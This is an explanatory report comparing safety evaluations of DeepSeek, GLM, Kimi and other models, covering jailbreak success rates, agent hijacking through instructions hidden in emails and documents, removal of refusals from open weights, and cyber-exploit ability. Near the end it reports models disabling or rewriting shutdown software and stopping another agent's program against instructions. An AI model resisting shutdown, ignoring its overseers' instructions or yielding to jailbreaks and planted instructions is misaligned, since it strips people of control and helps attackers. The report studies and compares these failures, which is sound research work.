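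NIST's release doesn't give the number of requests or name the American models in this test. The names matter because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. If it was one of the "reference models" and CAISI ran it without outside filters, its developer had trained fairly robust refusals into the weights, and DeepSeek could have done the same. If the comparison included only closed models, filters at OpenAI and Anthropic might explain part of the gap. For the hijacking test, NIST referred to "evaluated U.S. frontier models" instead, so the two comparison groups may have been different.

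The release also gives no compliance rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so it's impossible to tell whether R1-0528 usually refused them until it was jailbroken or rarely refused them at all. DeepSeek's own test of the bare R1 suggests that jailbreaks overcame its refusals, at least in the original version, since they raised its share of unsafe answers from 25% to 86%. The second figure is not far from CAISI's, although the questions, jailbreaks and model version were all different. The finding is hard to dismiss when the developer and a rival government agree to this extent.

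The 8% figure for the American models is less informative than the 94% for DeepSeek. American developers have had plenty of time to train against common jailbreaks, and UK AISI's experts, working with more patience, have broken every system they tested. CAISI's result is good evidence that a casual wrongdoer with a public prompt would have got much further with DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how far a determined one would have got with GPT-5.

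DeepSeek's models were more likely than the American ones to comply with a would-be hacker's requests, but they did worse on cyber tasks.

### Party narratives in English and Chinese

CAISI also tested how often the models repeated what it considered inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review, and CAISI asked them in English and Chinese.

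NIST (2025) explained the scoring in a follow-up that December. A model's score is the average percentage of Party talking points that it goes along with when asked a question. If a question had, say, ten talking points attached and the answer went along with one, that answer would score 10%. A score of 12% could therefore come from many answers containing a little propaganda or a few containing a lot, so it doesn't mean that 12% of the answers were propaganda.

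V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong, against 2 to 3% for the American models. NIST's headline, that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives, combines results that differ considerably by language. V3.1 would have shown an English speaker roughly twice as many as an American model, starting from a very low level, and a Chinese speaker four to six times as many.

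The low figures are a bit surprising, because Chinese law requires developers to teach their models the official line. Even in Chinese, V3.1 repeated only about an eighth of the talking points. The score may miss some of the censorship, though. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square doesn't repeat any talking points, so a refusal could be scored the same as an uncensored answer unless CAISI counted it separately.

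The American models scored 2 to 3%, so a model can score above zero without censorship. All these models learn from text that includes Chinese state media, and some official claims are repeated widely enough to turn up anywhere. Since CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, DeepSeek's extra matches must come from the training and not from the company's website filter.

### Performance, cost and adoption

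The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to Ticong. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, V3.1 scored 55% and the American systems scored 63 to 67%. FDD noted that the models were nearly level in science and mathematics. DeepSeek's newer models were far ahead of its older ones.

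GPT-5's 74% score on Cybench may be slightly too high. In a separate write-up on cheating in its tests, NIST found three instances of GPT-5 solving a Cybench task by looking up a solution online, and none of R1 or R1-0528 doing so. If those runs counted towards the score, removing them would lower it by at most 7.5 points, and GPT-5 would still be well ahead.

The cost result surprised people because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI compared the cost of finishing a task, including retries and tool calls, so a model with a low price per word can still cost more if it needs more words. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* misreported the result as DeepSeek costing 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents where V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs about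 54% more. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose these two models because they performed similarly, and acknowledged that this was an imperfect way to compare costs.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. This percentage also starts from a small base, because R1 came out only in late January. A count of actual use is more informative. In its first four weeks, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. According to Ticong, that was about 25% more than the American open-weight model handled in its first month.

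### The report's caveats and the release's confidence

CAISI's report is more careful than the announcement. In it, CAISI warns that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as MeriTalk quotes it, and that including a model does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Some of that is the usual language NIST uses to avoid appearing to endorse commercial products, and it doesn't mean that CAISI disowns its results. But according to Daily Security Review, CAISI also cautioned more specifically that the findings were preliminary and applied only to the domains and set-ups it had tested, and that later work should run for longer and cover more ways of deploying the models.

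CAISI also found that developers' own benchmark scores sometimes differed from its measurements, particularly in software engineering, where the developers' scores tended to be higher. It attributed the differences to factors such as how testers set up the agent, how much text they let it produce, and chance. The same factors affect CAISI's scores, so small gaps between models deserve little weight, unlike large ones such as the gap in the jailbreak test.

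NIST's release included none of these cautions. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself says that growing use of the models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. "Trailing far behind" is fair for hacking exercises and resistance to jailbreaks, but not for mathematics and science.

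The release is inconsistent about adoption. Its first line lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags behind American models, but the finding below it is that downloads had risen almost elevenfold. DeepSeek may well have had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but NIST gave no figure for that, and among open-weight models, DeepSeek was ahead in the OpenRouter data.

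## Did later government evaluations find the same weaknesses?

Later evaluations found some of the same weaknesses. From December 2025 to September 2026, CAISI published results on five more Chinese models from three companies. The fullest evaluation covers GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious cyber requests and resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. DeepSeek's 2025 models had done far worse on both counts. But GLM-5.2 never refused to work on software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. Some gaps have recurred across companies, but weak safeguards don't seem to be a fixed trait of Chinese models.

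Most of the later evaluations did not test safeguards. The table shows what CAISI reported on each model up to July 2026. CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI.

| Models and date | Capability | Harmful requests | Agent hijacking | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | yes | no | no | yes |
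| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | yes | no | no | no |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | cyber only | exploits and network attacks only | no | no |

The V4 Pro evaluation included no refusal results, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek had fixed the problem. CAISI later compared DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 with GLM-5.2 on the same safeguard tests. It judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models against both jailbreaks and hijacking.

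### Openly malicious requests and exploit development

CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July.

CAISI's 30 cyber requests covered planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks are just as useful to defenders. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it.

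CAISI also checked how many relevant keywords each reply contained, using a separate scoring guide for each question. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer less useful. For example, the bakery chatbot might write the whole play about the retiring baker but leave out the oven temperature. The 94% that NIST reported for R1-0528 in 2025 was the share of requests the model responded to, so some of those responses may also have lacked detail.

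In the exploit test, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. In ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, a model gets a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can, ranging from one that crashes V8 to one that runs any code the attacker likes. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten of these tasks, allowed up to 300 messages on each, and recorded when the model first refused, if at all.

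Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time. But other Chinese models behaved similarly. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more reluctant and occasionally refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. A model that randomly refuses half the time would refuse three times in a row only once in eight.

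GLM-5.2's two cyber results are consistent if its refusals depend on the user's stated purpose. The 30 requests stated a bad intention, while the exploit tasks looked like ordinary security research. CAISI similarly concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyber attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious. An attacker can leave the purpose out, so refusals like these mostly stop people who state it.

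Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse all exploit work. The developer of a closed model can limit this ability to people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave trusted defenders a head start, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai can't restrict GLM-5.2 in this way because it published the model's weights.

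### Biology questions

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in CAISI's tests. With or without jailbreaks, it still answered much more often and in more detail than the American models, which CAISI tested with their developers' filters on. As in the cyber test, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. Its main weakness in biology was that it answered plain questions, so users had little need for a jailbreak.

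Reflection AI's tests of eight Chinese models suggest similar weaknesses. GLM-5.2 also scored highest in Reflection's virology comparison, so its answers to virology questions may often be right.

CAISI's result may also help explain why Kimi K2.6 looked so strict in *RefusalBench* and so permissive in Reflection's test. CAISI ran K2.6 directly from its weights and didn't find it especially strict. This fits the idea that an outside filter caused the *RefusalBench* refusals, although CAISI also used different questions.

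### Hijacking

For the hijacking test, CAISI built a private benchmark called HijackEval, set in a simulated office. It paired four malicious tasks with three hiding places for the instructions (emails, calendar entries and documents), giving twelve combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on a practice set of scenarios, then used the most successful one on a fresh set. One of 31 attacks is likely to do well on the practice set by luck, so using a fresh set keeps that luck out of the final score.

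None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is the clearest contrast with 2025, when R1 agents reportedly tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests. Z.ai had published no results on agent security or safeguards, so nobody could have learned this from the developer. Perhaps Z.ai had a commercial reason to work on hijacking, since companies that pay for an agent don't want it to follow instructions in a stranger's email, while few customers will complain that a model is too willing to write exploits.

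Public attacks are a fairly easy test, because developers can train against them. CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, testing one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The ranking is tentative, because the search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. In CAISI's January 2025 experiment, tailored attacks usually beat a Claude model that had resisted most of the known ones, which is another reason not to read too much into the zero.

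### What "lower bound" means

CAISI describes its refusal results for open-weight models as a lower bound because it measured only how easily someone can misuse a model by prompting it. A person with the weights has other methods available and can use whichever works best:

$$m = \max(p_{\text{prompt}},\ p_{\text{retrain}},\ p_{\text{edit}}) \ge p_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here *m* is the share of harmful requests that this person can get answered, and each *p* is the share for one method: jailbreaks, further training, or abliteration. CAISI measured only jailbreaks and tested no copies with the refusals removed. To use invented numbers, if the best jailbreak got 10% of requests answered and an abliterated copy answered 95%, the published compliance rate would be 10%, but a determined user would get 95% answered.

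The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the refusals from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. If one person pays for this and shares the altered copy, anyone else can download it.

A prompting score is also a lower bound for a closed model, because someone may later find a better jailbreak, but the developer can then block it.

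Once the refusals are gone, the main limit on misuse is what the model can do. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That comparison is more useful than GLM-5.2's refusal rate for judging the danger from a serious attacker.

The lower-bound argument doesn't apply to hijacking in the same way, because the user is the victim and has no reason to remove the protection. GLM-5.2's resistance should therefore mostly remain when a company runs its own copy, though it could weaken if the company retrains the model for its own purposes. Open weights also help the attacker, who can download the model and practise on it in private.

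Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model can provide less of it once someone removes its refusals. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that the filtering was effective but might not last if someone trained the model further.

### Cyber ability, from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the company was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they called the results preliminary.

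K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24.4% but far behind the 76.2% average of the leading American models, which the two institutes didn't name (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 didn't manage to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the American models did so in 20 on average.

Small differences on this benchmark don't mean much. In CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4%, three points lower, and the best American model, Mythos Preview, had scored 57.2%. Changes in set-up could easily explain the three points, but they are less likely to explain the rise in the top American score from 57.2% to 76.2%, which probably reflects newer models.

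The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table shows how far each model got on average.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, which the average does not show. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had built in for the attacker.

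A success rate of one in ten is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3's price may differ, but ten attempts at GLM-5.2's price would cost less than $500. But on a real network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

Shen presented the K3 results as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. But within a month, in August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September.

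Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude models with safeguards. If this is right, the two-week delay didn't achieve much. By contrast, CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. Z.ai's safeguards may have become weaker, but it's at least as likely that the two teams asked the models for different things, since GLM-5.2 had never refused exploit work.

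UK AISI had planned to test K3 more fully once its weights were released, but by late November it had listed no further evaluation of a Chinese model.

### Can the 2025 and 2026 scores be compared?

The capability scores can, because CAISI puts models on a common scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

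$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Two models don't need to have taken all the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap to estimate how hard each task is.

CAISI then converts ability into a score, where each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The 2025 finding that DeepSeek trailed the best American models has held.

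By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference was especially large on tests that developers couldn't easily prepare for. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

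The cost finding has mostly reversed. In 2025, an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Censorship persisted in Chinese-language answers until at least late 2025. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, a rate similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. V3.1 had scored 12% in September 2025, but CAISI expanded the set of questions after that and warned that the scores weren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't show that censorship doubled. R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the 2025 tests, so heavy censorship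 and weak security don't necessarily go together.

In its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

The 2025 and 2026 jailbreak scores aren't directly comparable. The 2026 test was harder on the model in one way, because CAISI used the best of 30 jailbreaks instead of one common technique. It may have been easier in another, because only fully compliant replies counted against the model. The requests may also have changed. Still, scoring rules alone are very unlikely to explain why R1-0528 answered nearly everything while GLM-5.2 refused most requests. The 2025 result remains good evidence about DeepSeek's models of that year, but it doesn't describe every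 Chinese model since.

The hijacking scores have the same problem, and the July 2026 report doesn't update the "12 times" ratio. DeepSeek's models may have improved somewhat. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, but also serious gaps. CAISI could measure the change directly by running R1-0528 through its 2026 tests. It ran the model from downloaded weights in 2025, so it could do this even if DeepSeek withdrew the model.

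## Did independent and Chinese testers reach the same results?

Security firms, universities and Chinese institutes mostly agree with CAISI that jailbreaks easily get past the refusals trained into DeepSeek's models, but not that Chinese models are especially vulnerable. In some of their tests, American models did nearly as badly, and a few Chinese models did about as well as Claude.

### Cisco's 50 prompts

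The most repeated number about DeepSeek's safety, a 100% attack success rate for R1, comes from a test that Cisco published with University of Pennsylvania researchers on 31 January 2025. The team ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench, at a total cost of less than $50. The program was a successor to the team's earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model repeatedly writes and refines jailbreaks while an evaluator discards the unpromising ones. A request counted against R1 if the program found any jailbreak that worked.

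The 50 prompts in this test were harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) incorrectly described it as a test of 50 common jailbreak prompts.

R1 answered all 50, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 48, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 43. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model like R1, answered far fewer. According to SecurityWeek, the models other than R1 answered between 36% and 96%.

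With only 50 requests, each rate has a wide margin of error. A standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96.

| Model | Requests answered | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
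| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74–93% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16–40% |

The test doesn't show whether R1 is easier to jailbreak than Llama. If the two were equally easy to jailbreak, and two of the 100 attempts on them failed, both failures would be on the same model about half the time. R1 was probably easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o, because if those two were equally easy, all seven failures would be on the same model only about 1% of the time. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

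Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". That would not explain why Llama, which Meta trained with far more computing, did almost as badly. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek put little work into refusals.

Cisco also sells protection for AI systems, and its report recommends that companies use third-party guardrails. This gives it a reason to find models unsafe, including American ones. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a Cisco report on leading closed models, found that these models also failed when an attacker kept pressing over several turns of conversation. The models ranked differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests, and Conley and Chang warned that a single-turn rate alone may be a poor basis for security decisions.

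### Chinese tests in two languages

The Chinese government's own safety standard for generative AI services covers 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services with high security needs. Under this standard, content can be unsafe because it promotes terrorism or because it subverts the regime.

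Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, turned the standard into 3,100 test cases, available in Chinese and English. Most of the team worked at Beihang University in Beijing or at the Chinese security company 360. They left out the fifth group, which needs expert graders. They used GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models to judge the other four, and people checked samples. The averages below weight these four groups equally.

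| Unsafe answers to plain questions | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% |

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages. Nearly all of it comes from R1, whose rate was about 40 points higher in English, while V3's was less than 4 points higher.

R1 would have looked almost three times as unsafe to a tester who asked only in English as to one who asked only in Chinese. DeepSeek has to be more careful about politics in Chinese, but that can't be the main explanation, because R1's rate for commercial misconduct was also higher in English (69%) than in Chinese (28%). Perhaps DeepSeek did most of R1's safety training in Chinese.

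V3 had given safe answers to about nine in ten plain questions, but with jailbreaks it gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories. R1 typically gave unsafe answers to 80% to 90% of jailbreak prompts in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. Ying and colleagues blame R1's visible reasoning for making it less safe than V3, but that doesn't fit their own jailbreak results, in which V3 was less safe. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, R1 was the less safe model.

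Other Chinese models varied widely on the same jailbreak test. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, exceeded 85% in nine categories. Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 1.9%, which was lower than its average of about 4% without jailbreaks. DeepSeek's filtered service showed the same unexpected pattern in the company's tests of R1, so a filter on Tencent's service may partly explain Hunyuan's results.

### What counts as a failure

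A second Chinese team, at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, used the same government standard and got a very different result. For *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked the models plain questions in Chinese, without jailbreaks. R1 gave no harmful answers, and V3 gave them 0.43% of the time, probably two answers out of roughly 460.

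One team found that 22.5% of R1's answers in Chinese were unsafe, while the other found none. Both teams used the same standard, but they wrote different questions and graded the answers differently, which evidently mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues still concluded that DeepSeek's models had significant safety deficiencies, mainly because R1 refused only 67.6% of the risky questions, compared with 77.7% for the best model, an older Qwen. R1 refused just 32% of the questions about discrimination, but none of its answers to them were harmful. Answering a loaded question about women or migrants without saying anything harmful is arguably better than refusing to answer.

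The study also included multiple-choice questions, on which R1 scored 71%, V3 84% and the best Qwen model 91%. Some of these questions tested agreement with official positions. In one, the model had to say whether a man was inciting secession by posting evidence online that Ren'ai Reef, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, belongs to the Philippines. V3 answered no and was marked wrong, although an American tester looking for Party narratives would presumably have preferred that answer.

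### DeepSeek against older GPT models

A Canadian study shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the kind of attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used HarmBench to test seven kinds of attack on both model families. The table compares the study's largest DeepSeek model with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attack | DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | GPT-4 Turbo |
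|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 40.0% | 9.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Strings of characters optimised on other models | 39.3% | 22.3% |
| Jailbreaks reused from a TAP search | 52.8% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was much safer against plain requests and human-written jailbreaks, but its advantage disappeared against TAP. Wu and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 94% for TAP against GPT-4o. Cisco used a stronger attack related to TAP, which may be why GPT-4o did so badly in its test. An attack this strong succeeds close to 100% of the time against most models, which makes it hard to tell weak safeguards from very weak ones.

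The study provides little evidence about R1 itself because the DeepSeek models it tested were "distilled" versions, smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. The GPT models dated from 2023. Wu and colleagues report, surprisingly, that every DeepSeek model resisted all the jailbreaks about chemical and biological harm, while GPT models sometimes gave in. That finding needs caution because it is hard to reconcile with their description of a DeepSeek model producing a detailed chemical synthesis plan under attack.

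### Newer models

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, a Beijing team (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked Claude first of 22 models. The team tested the models with and without five jailbreak methods, on risks from hate speech to self-replication. Most of its members worked at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so they had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, an American company that campaigns for export controls on China.

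DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did as well as Claude or nearly as well. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less stable under attack, and Llama had looked safe until the team added jailbreaks. The results don't seem to divide clearly between American and Chinese models.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek tuned for long reasoning, was weaker than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures, which left it further behind Claude. The two versions share an architecture, so Speciale's extra tuning is the likely cause. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* raised the same possibility about R1 and V3. The overall comparison in *ForesightSafety Bench* is a ranking, however, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are.

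Another Beijing group, the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, reported in its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) that open-weight reasoning models tended to be more vulnerable to harmful prompts and jailbreaks. Most of the strong open-weight reasoning models at the time were Chinese, so it is hard to tell whether the models' openness or their developers' priorities caused this.

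Tests by Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, help a little here because they show how much Chinese developers differ from each other. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the results.

| Model | Safe answers overall | Resisted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
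| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |

The Chinese company MiniMax's M2 model equalled Claude. QwQ-32B was the most vulnerable to jailbreaks, as it had been among the five Chinese models that Ying and colleagues compared with DeepSeek's. This weakness is probably real, since two unrelated teams found it.

DeepSeek's 87% doesn't prove that the company had fixed its safeguards, though it looks good next to CAISI's 2025 results. The American research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested. DeepSeek may have weakened its safeguards between the two models, but FAR.AI more likely used better jailbreaks.

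### Two tests of DeepSeek in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found that DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash-1017, had improved but was still flawed. Most of the group's 34 evaluations tested whether an AI agent stays under human control, which is a separate question from whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

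According to AsiaOne, the model did better than earlier V4 systems in tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when it was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

That drop is encouraging, because a company running the model could add such an instruction itself. But instructions didn't always work. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

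In November, DeepSeek allowed a closer examination of its model in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which it commissioned from the Chinese safety organisation. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no chance to revise or veto the findings. It compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

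Concordia found that V4 Pro was much safer than its predecessor, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. External guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The guardrails also reduced how often the model rewrote shutdown scripts, from 40% of the relevant cases to 12%. The 40% rate is almost the same as Fangcun's 39%, though the two groups tested different models and may have used different scenarios. Both groups also warned that the models often seemed to know they were being tested, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what would happen in ordinary use.

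Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas it examined, so a weak safeguard matters less on this model than on a stronger one. It still matters because V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model also beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might make some laboratory troubleshooting easier.

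### Where testers with different interests agree

Concordia, the Chinese universities, Cisco and CAISI all found that DeepSeek's trained refusals failed under deliberate attack, though their interests differed. Concordia's finding carries extra weight because its client had little to gain from it. The Chinese universities had no stake in Washington's case against DeepSeek, Cisco would profit from alarm about any company's models, and CAISI was carrying out a White House plan to win the AI race. Concordia and DeepSeek itself also found that filters outside the model restore much of the lost protection.

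These testers differ more in their interests than in their methods. Cisco, Wu and colleagues, and DeepSeek all used HarmBench, and both DeepSeek and the Beihang team used GPT-4o as a grader. If GPT-4o tends to label harmless answers unsafe, that error will appear in both sets of results. But it couldn't easily explain a jump from about 10% to nearly 100% when jailbreaks are added, because the same grader judged the answers with and without them.

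The testers did not agree on how DeepSeek ranks against other models. DeepSeek's models were close to Claude in Beijing's tests, level with Llama in Cisco's and far behind American models in CAISI's. Some of this is because the testers used different model versions, but results for the same version can also change a lot when the tester changes the language or the attack. The evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are easy to break is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how far it trails other models.

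### What Chinese developers publish

Outside tests matter more when developers publish little themselves. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
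|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine launch-day results are among the 31. That leaves 13 releases with some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The 3.6% figure weights every release equally, so a minor variant from 2021 counts as much as a flagship model from 2026. The companies may also have tested models privately. But customers can't use private results, and nine launch-day results in more than five years is still a very poor record.

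DeepSeek's published tests of R1 are unusually detailed, but they weren't available to people deciding whether to download the model at launch. They compare R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a month after R1. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro came out on 26 November 2026, more than three months after the August date in the model's name.

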